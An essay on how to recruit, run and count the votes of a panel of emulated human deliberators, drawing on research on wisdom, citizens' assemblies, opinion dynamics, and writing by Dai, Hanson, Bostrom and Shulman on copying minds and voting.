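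Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested moral judgment by giving pairs of dilemmas to 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and about 1,400 people outside academia. In one dilemma, someone can divert a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, they can save the five only by pushing a person in front of it. The order in which people read the cases changed philosophers' answers about as much as anyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, philosophers who were made to pause and think, or who considered themselves experts on the issue, were no less susceptible to the order of the cases.

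These findings are evidence against using philosophy degrees to identify wise people. Philosophers may still reason better than others overall, since the studies tested only a few biases in a short questionnaire, whereas a panel could revisit the same dilemma in every possible order.

Psychologists have also tried to measure wisdom directly. Igor Grossmann and his colleagues ask people to think through a conflict, then score them on whether they recognise the limits of their knowledge, consider other points of view and look for compromise. In 2017 Justin Brienza and Grossmann reported that Americans of higher social class reasoned less wisely about conflicts with other people. A project that used university degrees as a sign of wisdom might therefore select against this kind of wisdom. However, people who reason wisely about personal conflicts may not reason well about population ethics.

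Wise reasoning also depends on the situation. Ethan Kross and Grossmann found in 2014 that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's partner being unfaithful than about their own. The difference vanished when they thought about their own case from an outsider's perspective. If ordinary people can reason more wisely by changing their perspective, a project might gain more from running the deliberation well than from searching for the wisest people.

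### Whether wisdom confers authority

Even if a project could find the wisest people, it would still need to justify letting them decide for everyone else. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better should therefore be in charge. He thinks political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. A devout person, for example, could reasonably reject a list of the wisest people if the examiners who chose them were mostly secular academics.

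His other objection applies even to people who care only about good results. Any educated group may share the biases of the kind of people who get an education, and these could do more harm than the education does good. For example, people who have spent their lives in universities might overvalue knowledge and undervalue having children. Quotas wouldn't correct a bias like this if nobody had noticed it.

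Jason Brennan, the best-known living defender of epistocracy, argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, though he accepts that knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to rule. If a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence, he can object that such a jury shouldn't have power over him, and Brennan thinks citizens can object to ignorant voters for the same reason. He also doubts that excluding uninformed people would hurt the groups they belong to. Voters mostly support what they believe is good for the country rather than for themselves, and uninformed voters often don't know which policies would help them.

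Brennan's claim about unselfish voters may not apply to the panel. In a national election, one vote hardly ever changes the result, so people give up almost nothing by voting unselfishly. A panellist with one of 100 votes on the future of humanity would have far more reason to favour people like herself. Brennan's argument about competence does apply, but it only justifies turning away candidates who can't follow an argument. It doesn't justify choosing the wisest, such as preferring a brilliant philosopher to a farmer who can follow one.

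Brennan also suggests correcting for bias with what he calls government by simulated oracle. Everyone votes, takes a short test of political knowledge and gives their demographic details. Statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. Its aim is close to output representativeness, and it doesn't require anyone to die. But the method relies on the votes of well-informed people in each group. It can't estimate what farmers would think after 1,000 years of reflection, because no farmer has reflected for that long.

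The philosopher Alexander Guerrero defends lotteries on different grounds. In *Against Elections* (2014) he argues that voters know too little to hold politicians to account, which lets powerful interests capture those politicians. He would replace the legislature with a separate chamber for each policy area. Each chamber would have about 300 members, who would hear from experts before deciding. Choosing the members by lot would make it hard to buy influence over them, because nobody would know in advance who they would be.

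A wisdom test would lose a lottery's protection against manipulation, because whoever wrote the questions would have great influence over who sat on the panel. A company that wanted to fill space with artificial minds could fund sympathetic philosophy departments years in advance. People can also lie about themselves to fit a lottery's quotas, but they would still have to be drawn.

### Whether moral questions have correct answers

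The jury theorem and Estlund's account of epistocracy both assume that there is a correct answer. If there is, and it is the same for everyone, the panel's accuracy matters, and its resemblance to humanity is useful only as protection against shared mistakes. A panel of 100 atheists would be no worse for being unrepresentative if atheism were true and their other views were sound.

Wyeth, who suggested selecting for philosophical competence, doesn't believe in correct values of this kind. He thinks people's values are so complex that working them out exactly more or less requires running the person's mind. On that view, a gifted philosopher may be very good at discovering her own values without learning much about the farmer's. Competence would still help panellists avoid factual errors and contradictions. But if there are no values beyond each person's own, a panel of the wisest would discover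 its own members' values, so it matters much more that the panel resembles humanity.

Dai describes an intermediate possibility, that there are no facts about what everyone should value but there are facts about how to turn vague feelings and conflicting intuitions into consistent preferences. A philosopher could then know the right method and still need the farmer to supply the intuitions.

Philosophers disagree about which view is right. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and about 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The project has to choose the panel before the panel can settle the question, so it needs a design that works tolerably well whichever view is true.

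### Lotteries with a threshold, advisers and second chambers

One compromise is to draw lots among everyone who passes a test. How much this distorts the panel depends on the pass mark. Suppose humanity consists of two groups of equal size whose scores follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher, perhaps because its members had more schooling.

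| Who can enter the lottery | Share of seats going to the higher-scoring group |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% |
| All but the lowest-scoring 10 per cent | 52% |
| The top 1 per cent | 80% |
| Only the 100 highest scorers in the world | 95% |

Setting a low bar hardly changes the panel's make-up, but choosing only the top scorers almost entirely excludes groups whose average scores are modestly lower. Brennan's argument about competence supports only the low bar. The test could ask candidates to follow an argument, explain the other side's view fairly and say what the panel is deciding. They would have to be able to take it aloud and in their own language, or it would mostly measure schooling.

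Even a simple test can be abused. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, often by giving them harder questions or marking them more strictly. The project could reduce this risk by publishing the questions and having examiners mark transcripts without knowing who the candidates were.

Another compromise is to choose the panel by lottery and give it wise advisers who can't vote. Citizens' assemblies already hear from experts, but the emulated panel couldn't easily consult living experts because every reply would take years of subjective time, so the advisers would have to be emulations too. If they took ten of the 100 places, the margin of error on an even split would widen only from 9.8 to 10.3 percentage points.

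This arrangement suits Dai's middle position especially well, because advisers could teach methods of reasoning while the panellists kept control of the values. It also meets part of Estlund's objection, since the advisers would have expertise but no authority over the panel. They could still greatly influence panellists who had listened to them for centuries. The panel should therefore be able to dismiss its advisers, and the project should choose some who disagree with one another, including religious philosophers.

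The project could also divide its 100 places between two chambers, one chosen for wisdom and one by lot, and require both to approve anything irreversible. If each chamber approved 80 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones, and their mistakes were independent, the two together would approve 64 per cent of the good proposals and only 4 per cent of the bad. That trade-off would make sense when rejected proposals can be reconsidered but approved ones can't be undone. But the mistakes wouldn't be fully independent if the chambers talked to each other, and with only 50 members the lottery chamber's margin of error would rise to about 14 percentage points. If the chambers disagreed for centuries about the most important questions, whoever set the default for a deadlock would in effect have decided them.

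## Whether a long deliberation leaves the panel representative

Suppose the project has solved every recruitment problem, and its 100 panellists begin with the same spread of opinions as humanity. Forty-five of them support filling other star systems with artificial minds, as does 45 per cent of the world. After 1,000 subjective years, 80 of them support it, so the panel no longer resembles the people it is meant to represent, most of whom still oppose the plan. But if the number had stayed at 45, the project would have learned little that it couldn't have learned from a survey, which wouldn't have required anyone to die.

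### The mirror and the filter

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has argued since 2015 that deliberation makes citizens' assemblies less representative of the public. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, says that supporters of assemblies want both a mirror, meaning a random sample whose views match the public's, and a filter, meaning information and discussion that turn raw opinions into considered ones. She argues that the filter undermines the mirror because people who have studied an issue together are more like experts on it than like ordinary citizens. She calls it "usurpation" to present their voice as the people's. The difference is hard to spot because they started as ordinary citizens. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, compares calling such people "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a representative can embody the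 people.

Lafont also points out that even a perfect sample splits into a majority and a minority, though both have heard the same arguments. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce, so he can't trust a sample's majority until he knows which side it took. If 80 panellists support the plan and 20 oppose it, the farmer's neighbours in Bihar learn how humanity might divide, but not which side any of them would take.

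The political scientist James Fishkin accepts that members come to differ from the public, and thinks deliberation is meant to have this effect. He developed Deliberative Polling, in which a random sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues for a few days and answers it again. The second set of answers is evidence of what the public would think if it had deliberated. One of his examples is a 2011 poll on pensions in Japan. Before the discussion, 69 per cent of the sample wanted individual pension funds to replace the state system. Support fell to 29 per cent afterwards, mainly because participants did not want to bear the investment risk themselves. Fishkin asks which majority a government should follow, and compares this to choosing between a jury's votes before and after a trial.

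Lafont and Fishkin disagree less than this suggests. Lafont grants that a well-run Deliberative Poll reflects what most citizens would think if they were informed, but denies that this entitles the sample to decide for them. Both therefore assume that the people in the sample changed their minds as the public would have. That assumption is plausible for a weekend spent discussing pensions, but it is the main thing in doubt for a panel that deliberates for 1,000 years.

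Fishkin's reply depends on output representativeness, which a single panel can't demonstrate. Support for the plan may have risen from 45 to 80 because someone found an argument that would persuade most people anywhere, or because a well-liked panellist changed her mind in year 12 and the others gradually followed. The final vote would be the same either way. Transcripts would help, but people can give good reasons for an opinion they adopted out of loyalty. The farmer could sincerely believe that she was still guided from within, as Mansbridge puts it, by principles her neighbours share.

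Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, call the ideal a person's "full-consideration" attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. They list three ways group discussion could miss it: discussion might make members' views more alike, push them towards the nearer extreme, or let some members pull the rest towards their own views. A thousand years of deliberation is closer to unlimited reflection than any assembly has come, but it also gives each of these distortions more time to develop.

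### One panel is one observation

Spada and Peixoto compare an assembly to one group in a clustered trial, an experiment that applies a treatment to whole groups instead of individuals. Suppose researchers want to know how well children read after a year of a new teaching method. If they test 100 pupils in one class, a good result might be due to the teacher. Testing ten pupils in each of ten classes would give better evidence from the same number of pupils. A panel is like a class, and deliberation is like the teaching method. The aim is to estimate the average result across all the panels the project might have run.

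Suppose there are *J* panels with *k* members each. The variance of their average verdict is

variance = *σ*<sub>b</sub>²/*J* + *σ*<sub>w</sub>²/(*Jk*)

Here *σ*<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between panels, which comes from accidents such as who spoke first or who befriended whom, and *σ*<sub>w</sub>² is the variance among members of the same panel. Suppose accidents typically move a panel's final level of support by 10 percentage points, so *σ*<sub>b</sub>² is 0.01, and members divide about evenly, so *σ*<sub>w</sub>² is 0.25.

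| Design | Variance from differences between panels | Variance from differences within panels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel of 100 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 11 points |
| One panel of 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 10 points |
| Ten panels of 10 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 6 points |
| Ten panels of 100 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 4 points |

Adding 9,900 people to a single panel reduces the error by only about one point, while splitting the original 100 people into ten panels reduces it by about five.

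Small panels probably vary more than large ones, because one forceful member has a bigger effect. But ten panels of 10 keep their advantage unless accidents typically move each panel by more than about 32 points, rather than 10 points. A more serious drawback is that a random panel of 10 has a 35 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of humanity, so several panels might never hear that group's arguments. Four panels of 25 would be a reasonable compromise, with a typical error of 7 points and a 7 per cent chance of each panel missing the group.

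If a panel's members come to agree completely, the variance within the panel is zero and all the remaining error comes from differences between panels. The effective number of deliberators is then one, however many people the project has scanned.

Averaging several panels can't correct a mistake they all share. Spada and Peixoto give the example of panels that all leave out people with crucial information, and suggest recruiting one large representative sample and dividing it at random. They note that averaging is easy when every panel ranks the same options but hard when each writes its own proposals. They know of no assembly that has combined several independent panels in this way. Averaging would be even harder with emulated panels, because after a few centuries apart they might not even describe the options in the same terms. The project could ask every panel the same fixed list of questions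 at the end, but by then the panellists might consider some of the questions confused.

### What days and months of discussion do to opinions

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll that brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants met in moderated groups of about 13, read briefing papers that set out both sides, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They rated 47 policy proposals before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions but took no part in the discussions.

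On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats began far apart. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent over the weekend, and Democratic opposition to it rose from 58 to 75 per cent. Republican support for continuing DACA, which protects people brought into the country illegally as children, rose from 36 to 61 per cent. The control group hardly changed. The parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left in the other four policy areas, so they didn't simply adopt one side's programme.

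The weekend's small groups, about 40 in all, read the same briefing papers and heard the same experts. If those had left out an important argument, every group might have missed it, so the groups don't count as 40 separate observations.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) found that ten months after the weekend of deliberation, participants' views on the 26 proposals had moved much of the way back, and little effect remained relative to the control group. Yet a year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people follow politics more closely, and that this later affected their votes.

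Participants may have gone back to their old views because they forgot the arguments, or because their new views had depended partly on being with the other participants in Dallas. Emulated panellists never go home, so they would be less likely to go back to their old views, but the project would also lose a chance to find out which of their new views depended on being with the group.

Discussion among people who already agree can instead make their views more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They met in small groups in either mostly liberal Boulder or mostly conservative Colorado Springs. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade,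 Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that people's views also became more alike, and that both changes appeared even in opinions they gave anonymously. This means they weren't just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear. Juries seem to behave similarly. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, they tend to award far higher punitive damages than the median juror favoured before the discussion.

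Sunstein (2000) had already noticed that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise, and credited their setting, in which organisers provide material on each issue. Mixed membership probably helps too. The Colorado experiment was small, but it suggests that the emulated panel would be most at risk of polarising on subjects where nearly all volunteers agree, such as whether a person can survive as software. Members from 60 countries could still be as like-minded on that question as the Boulder groups were, and centuries of friendly discussion might make them certain of what began as a hunch most of them shared.

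The Good Council, Marlene Engelhorn's Austrian assembly on wealth, provides evidence over a longer period. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compares the assembly's 50 members with 305 volunteers who were not selected, to estimate the effect of deliberating. It also compares those volunteers with 1,002 residents in a general survey, to estimate the effect of self-selection.

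After six weekends of deliberation, council members were about 31 percentage points more likely than the volunteers who weren't selected to know roughly how much of Austria's wealth the richest 1 per cent own. Deliberation didn't increase their support for taxing wealth and inheritances. That support had little room to rise, since it averaged 93 on a scale from 0 to 100 among the volunteers who weren't selected. The public averaged 76. The council differed from the public on this question mostly because of who had volunteered.

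Members did come to agree more on the details. Of the 39 who answered, 87 per cent wanted a wealth tax to exempt the first €1 million, and 77 per cent wanted the same exemption for inheritances. Eight months later, members' views were still more alike than those of the other volunteers, though only 56 per cent of members completed that survey. The €1 million figure was already on the council's website, and members discussed it repeatedly. Perhaps most well-informed Austrians would choose it anyway, but a council whose website suggested €2 million might have settled on that instead. We can't tell which is true from a single council.

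### How one member can set the consensus

People can reach agreement without anyone finding a better argument. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which they do so just by averaging one another's opinions. Each person *i* starts with an opinion *x*<sub>i</sub>, which is a number. In every round, they replace it with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

new *x*<sub>i</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>

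Here *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, and the weights each person gives, including the weight on their own opinion, add up to 1. If everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, and gives some weight to their own opinion, the whole group approaches

consensus = Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>

where the *x*<sub>i</sub> are the starting opinions and *s*<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s share of the influence. A person's influence depends on how much weight others give them and on how influential those others are, so that *s*<sub>j</sub> = Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub>. The consensus is sure to equal the starting average only if everyone has the same influence. This happens when each person receives a total weight of 1, counting the weight they give themselves.

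Suppose the farmer, an engineer and a philosopher are deciding what percentage of the reachable star systems should go to artificial minds. The farmer starts at 0, the engineer at 30 and the philosopher at 90, so the average is 40. If each gives half the weight to their own opinion and a quarter to each of the others, their opinions after one round are 30, 37.5 and 52.5. After two rounds they are about 37.5, 39.4 and 43.1, and they eventually converge on 40.

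Now suppose the farmer and the engineer admire the philosopher, who is surer of himself than they are.

| | Weight on the farmer | Weight on the engineer | Weight on the philosopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Engineer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Philosopher | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total received | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The philosopher has 75 per cent of the influence and the other two have 12.5 per cent each, so the group now settles at 0.125 × 0 + 0.125 × 30 + 0.75 × 90, or about 71. The farmer moves from 0 to 57 in the first round alone.

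If the philosopher never listens to anyone, the consensus is 90, even if the others give him only 1 per cent of their weight. At 1 per cent, and assuming the farmer and the engineer give each other the same weight, their average opinion rises from 15 to about 22 after ten rounds and is within a hundredth of a point of 90 after 1,000. If a round takes a year, the philosopher has little influence in the first decade but completely determines the outcome by the end. Short experiments could easily miss this effect.

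A project shouldn't necessarily try to give everyone equal influence, though. If the philosopher has a good argument that would persuade most of humanity too, 71 may be closer than 40 to what humanity would conclude. Preserving the starting average only keeps the panel similar to the public as it was before deliberating. Unequal influence makes the verdict less representative when the influence comes from charm or stubbornness, because another panel would have different charming and stubborn people. The model also leaves out new ideas, since nobody in it can end up outside the range of the starting opinions. A real panel might think of an answer that no one held at the beginning.

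### What centuries might do

Any account of what centuries of deliberation would do to a panel is conjecture. A thousand years is about 30,000 times as long as the Good Council's six weekends. Monasteries and universities have lasted for centuries, but they regularly take in new members who grew up elsewhere, which the panel of 100 would not do.

The deliberators might converge on answers that any thoughtful group would reach. This depends on how strongly good arguments influence their opinions compared with chance events. Suppose chance events shift a panel's average opinion by about one point a year in a random direction. If nothing counteracts these shifts, the average's typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of time, to 10 points after a century and about 32 after 1,000 years. Two panels that began with identical opinions could then easily end up on opposite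 sides of an issue.

But suppose that good arguments also move the panel 5 per cent of the way towards the best-supported answer each year. Its typical distance from that answer then settles at about 3 points, so even a weak pull can prevent a lot of drift. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether moral arguments pull people steadily in one direction. Anyone who expects the result of a long reflection to be more than chance has to assume that they do.

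Over such a long time, accidents could make a panel's views drift from humanity's. A quarrel in year 30 might discredit an idea for centuries, or the panellists might keep deferring to whoever won the early debates. Running several panels would expose this kind of drift, because each panel would have different quarrels. But some causes of drift would affect every panel in the same way. All the panellists would live without bodies or growing children, and they might share the same software errors. Ten panels could then agree with one another and all be wrong about what humanity would think.

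Unlike a citizens' assembly, the project could save every emulation's starting state and run the same 100 people through the deliberation several times, with the topics in a different order each time. This would need more computing but no more scans. It would show how much the outcome depends on accidents of discussion, but not how much it depends on which 100 people were scanned. Other tests could help separate the possible causes of a change in the panel's views.

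| Test | If good arguments caused the change | If accidents in one group caused it | If emulated life caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run several panels in the same conditions | Similar verdicts | Different verdicts | Similar verdicts |
| Give some panels simulated bodies and families | Similar verdicts | Different verdicts, with no pattern | Verdicts that vary with the conditions |
| Explain the panel's reasons to living people | Many are persuaded | Few are persuaded | Few are persuaded |

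The last test is the least reliable, because living people might reject a sound argument that takes 50 years to understand, or accept a bad one because the panel has had centuries to polish it. The project should also start the panels with different mixes of opinion. If a panel of mostly sceptics and a panel of mostly enthusiasts both end up supporting artificial minds, bias in the volunteer pool is less likely to explain the result.

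The public's views will also change while the panel deliberates. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021. If a panel had gone into isolation in 1996 and its support had stayed at 27 per cent, it would not have matched the public that had to live with its verdict in 2021. If its support had risen to 70 per cent, its organisers might have credited deliberation with a change that also happened outside the panel.

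This would matter little if the 1,000 subjective years took one calendar year. But at five times human speed they would take 200 years, and everyone the panel resembled at the start would be dead by the end. Regular surveys could show whether the panel and the public were moving in the same direction, though not which had better reasons. The project could also add new panellists from each generation. But the newcomers would have little influence on the verdict if they deferred to colleagues who had been debating for centuries, as the farmer and the engineer defer to the philosopher in the example.

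## Copying deliberators and counting their votes

One person, one vote works in ordinary elections partly because nobody can produce a new adult voter in less than 18 years, and children often grow up to disagree with their parents. A project could copy an emulation as fast as its computers can move the data, and at first the copy would agree with the original about everything. If every running mind had a vote, whoever controlled the computers could win any election by copying emulations that agreed with them.

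The project can't just declare that copies don't count, because the original and the copy both remember growing up, volunteering and going to be scanned, and only a record of which file came first distinguishes them. After enough time apart, they may disagree as much as any two people. A good rule would give nobody a reason to make copies to gain votes, but would still treat the people those copies become fairly.

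### Dr Evil's trillion copies

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Wei Dai's 2010 short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* attacked the idea. It is set in 2045, a week before a research institute is due to switch on such an AI, which will give every human's wishes equal weight.

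A rival called Dr Evil can't build his own AI in time, but he can scan brains, so he decides to upload himself and make a trillion copies. This would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1 per cent of the weight. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI treats identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a unique experience before he stores it. The copies still share nearly all their data, so they compress enough to fit.

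Readers suggested repairs, but most of them caused new problems. The AI could count similar minds as one, but then ordinary people who resemble each other would count for less too. It could count only people who were alive in a particular year, such as 2000, but Dai asked why that would be fair, since it favours the groups that had the most children in the previous century. A small group of moral philosophers could decide how much each mind counts, but someone would have to choose the philosophers. Dai had come to suspect that it is a mistake to base ethics on adding up everyone's preferences, and said he wasn't pointing out a technical flaw for others to patch.

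A panel is easier to protect against copying than humanity as a whole, because the project has a list of the panel's 100 templates from before anyone made a copy. The project still has to decide what being on the list entitles a template to.

### What people would accept for themselves

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what humans would do if they could multiply as easily as software. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond or get a permit. If people could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, people might have to share their voting power with their copies.

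Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two minds with the same functioning and experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. A voting rule therefore can't assume that copies matter less. One test of whether a limit on emulations is unfair discrimination is whether humans would accept it for themselves in the same position. If they would, the limit may be acceptable.

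*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. It also suggests that governments might limit the political power of illegal copies to remove the incentive to make them. These ideas are tentative, and the last one has the drawback of penalizing copies that have done nothing wrong.

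In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among emulations, one participant suggested punishing an emulation that illegally copies itself by transferring all its property and rights to the copy. Another replied that this wouldn't deter anyone, because an emulation about to copy itself has no reason to care more about one of the resulting minds than the other.

The project would have good reasons to copy deliberators, although the simplest rule for the panel would be to ban copies altogether. The project would need backups in case of hardware failure, and it might want to repeat the deliberation with the same people or add deliberators without paying for more scans.

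### Hanson's forecast of a few hundred families

Outside the panel, employers might make copies on a far larger scale. The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition would leave most emulations descended from a small number of people. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, illustrates this with an uploaded contract lawyer:

1. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy's life would be worth living, which requires wages high enough for some minimum standard of living.
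2. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying can then continue without a rich sponsor.
3. The copies compete for work, so wages fall until they are close to the lowest that any capable uploaded lawyer will accept.
4. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs, and a large share of contract lawyers are now copies of one person.

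Most uploads could refuse to copy themselves without changing the outcome, as long as a few were willing. If the same thing happened in every occupation, a population of trillions could descend from only a few people in each.

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and his estimate of the number of clans has varied. In 1994 he thought the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs if scanning stayed expensive compared with copying. His blog post *The Future of Inequality* predicts a few hundred well-known clans, though probably none would make up more than a third of the population. It compares clans to brands of food and sporting goods, where a few big firms hold most of the market in most product categories. People might also prefer to deal with types of person they already know. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans.

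Hanson notes that this process is limited because copies of one person think alike, which is a handicap in work that needs creativity. Law could also stop the process at the first step. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld accepts much of Hanson's forecast but tentatively expects more regulation. Hanson argues in his book that limiting copies would be hard because it would take strong global coordination and surveillance.

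The forecast also assumes that employers will still want emulated workers when AI can do so many jobs. *Why Age of Em Will Happen* argues that no single team is likely to invent human-level AI in one leap, so some work should be left for emulations, and that the scenario would matter even if they earned only 10 per cent of world income. This assumption now looks like the weakest part of the case, since AI already does a lot of paid work and nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. But even a small emulated workforce could consist mostly of copies of a few people.

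In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan disagrees with Hanson about which humans would be copied. He thinks employers would choose the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Another Econlib passage doubts that such workers would form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams. If these emulations could vote, their owners might control the votes.

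A commenter on Hanson's blog post argued that the number of emulations may have no useful meaning if users start a mind when they need it and delete it when it finishes, thousands of times a day and often in parallel. Nobody could then apply a rule that gives each emulation a vote, let alone apply it fairly.

### Whether the same pressure would shape a panel

Panellists don't earn wages, so the argument about contract lawyers doesn't apply to them directly. But copies of a few templates could still make up most of the panel if whoever paid for the copies preferred certain people. Operators would prefer emulations that ran reliably, got on with their colleagues and didn't ask to stop. If the farmer from Bihar missed her family and said so every day, while an engineer enjoyed the work, the project would probably copy the engineer. Caplan's worry about docile workers is therefore relevant to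 deliberators too.

Ageing might add to this pressure. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries emulations can no longer compete with younger ones and have to retire. Suppose the project reviews the panel every 250 years, finds each time that a fifth of the remaining templates can no longer follow new arguments, and fills their seats with copies of the others. After three reviews, only 51 of the original 100 templates would be left. The project could keep all 100 by restarting each failing panellist from an earlier saved version, but the restarted panellists would lose centuries of memories.

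### How much power identical votes have

Suppose the project runs one template as 99 copies and the other 99 templates once each. Half of the 198 votes then belong to copies of one person. If those copies always agree, the 98 extra copies reduce the effective number of deliberators from 100 to about four.

The number rises as the copies diverge. The table assumes that the other 99 panellists are independent of the copies and of each other.

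| Correlation between the copies' views | Effective number of deliberators |
|---|---|
| 1 (always agree) | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 34 |
| 0.02 | 100 |
| 0 (independent) | 198 |

Giving each copy a vote makes the panel more reliable only if the correlation between copies falls below 0.02. A correlation that low seems unlikely for people with the same genes and the same first 40 years of life, since even the views of strangers from the same country can be more correlated than that.

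A group much smaller than a majority can control a majority vote. Suppose 30 of a panel's 100 votes belong to copies that always vote together, while the other 70 panellists decide independently. The British scientist Lionel Penrose, in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf, in 1965, separately proposed measuring a voter's power by how often that voter can change the result. The usual calculation treats everyone else's vote as a coin toss.

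A proposal needs 51 votes to pass. If 20 or fewer of the independent panellists support it, it fails whatever the bloc does. If 51 or more do, it passes whatever the bloc does. In every other case the bloc decides, and the probability of that is

Σ C(70, *i*)/2<sup>70</sup>, for *i* from 21 to 50

where C(70, *i*) is the number of ways of choosing *i* supporters from 70 people. The answer is about 99.97 per cent. The bloc is so powerful because independent votes mostly cancel out. Among 70 coin tosses, the typical gap between heads and tails is only about eight, and 30 votes easily outweigh it.

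Each independent panellist now decides the result in about one ballot in 7,300, compared with about 8 per cent of ballots on a panel of 100 independent people. The bloc has 30 times as many votes as any other panellist but is about 7,300 times as likely to decide the result. Even a bloc of ten facing 90 independent votes would decide the result about 70 per cent of the time.

These figures exaggerate the bloc's power on questions where most panellists agree, because people don't vote by tossing coins. The bloc would still win about 97 per cent of the time if each of the 70 had a 60 per cent chance of opposing it. At 70 per cent, it would win only slightly more than half the time.

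Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. It would only replace the copies' near-total control of the result with a complete veto. If a proposal needed 80 votes, the bloc of 30 could hardly ever force one through, but nothing could pass without it, because the other panellists have only 70 votes.

### Four ways of counting

Suppose the engineer runs as 30 copies from the first day and everyone else runs as a single copy, which makes 129 emulations. The engineer's copies work in different groups, make different friends and read different books. After 300 subjective years, 18 of the engineer's copies support filling other star systems with artificial minds and 12 oppose it.

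| Rule | Engineer's share of all votes | How the 30 copies' votes count |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per template | 1% | One vote for the plan |
| Votes weighted by the population each template stands for | 1% if all stand for equal numbers | All of the engineer's weight for the plan |
| Votes by running time | 23% | 18 full votes for, 12 against |
| Votes fixed at the start and divided among copies | 1% | 0.6 of a vote for, 0.4 against |

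With one vote per template, nobody gains votes by making copies. The engineer's copies would have to settle on a common position, and Hanson noted in 1994 that large families of copies could easily find someone to represent them in a legislature. But the 12 opponents would have no effect on the result, which would be the same if all 30 copies agreed.

Weighting votes by population is common in federal bodies such as the European Union, according to Plurality. It also removes the incentive to copy, as long as the weight is given to the template rather than to each copy. If the farmer stood for 160 million people and the engineer for 40 million, she would have four votes to the engineer's one. Penrose thought that national representatives should have votes in proportion to the square root of their country's population, which would reduce the ratio to two to one. He argued that a citizen's chance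 of swinging a national vote shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. His argument doesn't apply to the panel, because the people the farmer stands for don't vote on how she should vote.

The bigger difficulty is that the farmer's weight depends on whom she resembled when she was scanned. By year 300 she may no longer think like any of those 160 million people, yet she still has four votes. Unequal weights also lower the effective number of deliberators, so it would be better to balance the panel when drawing its members.

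Weighting votes by running time would count a mind running twice as fast as two minds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that one vote per emulation works badly but that weighting votes by speed seems feasible, although it would need intrusive monitoring. Dr Evil would get no votes for stored copies that never run. Splitting one fast mind into ten slow ones wouldn't gain votes either, but running all ten at full speed would give their owner ten times as many. The rule therefore gives more power to the rich, as a participant in *Ideas wanted* objected.

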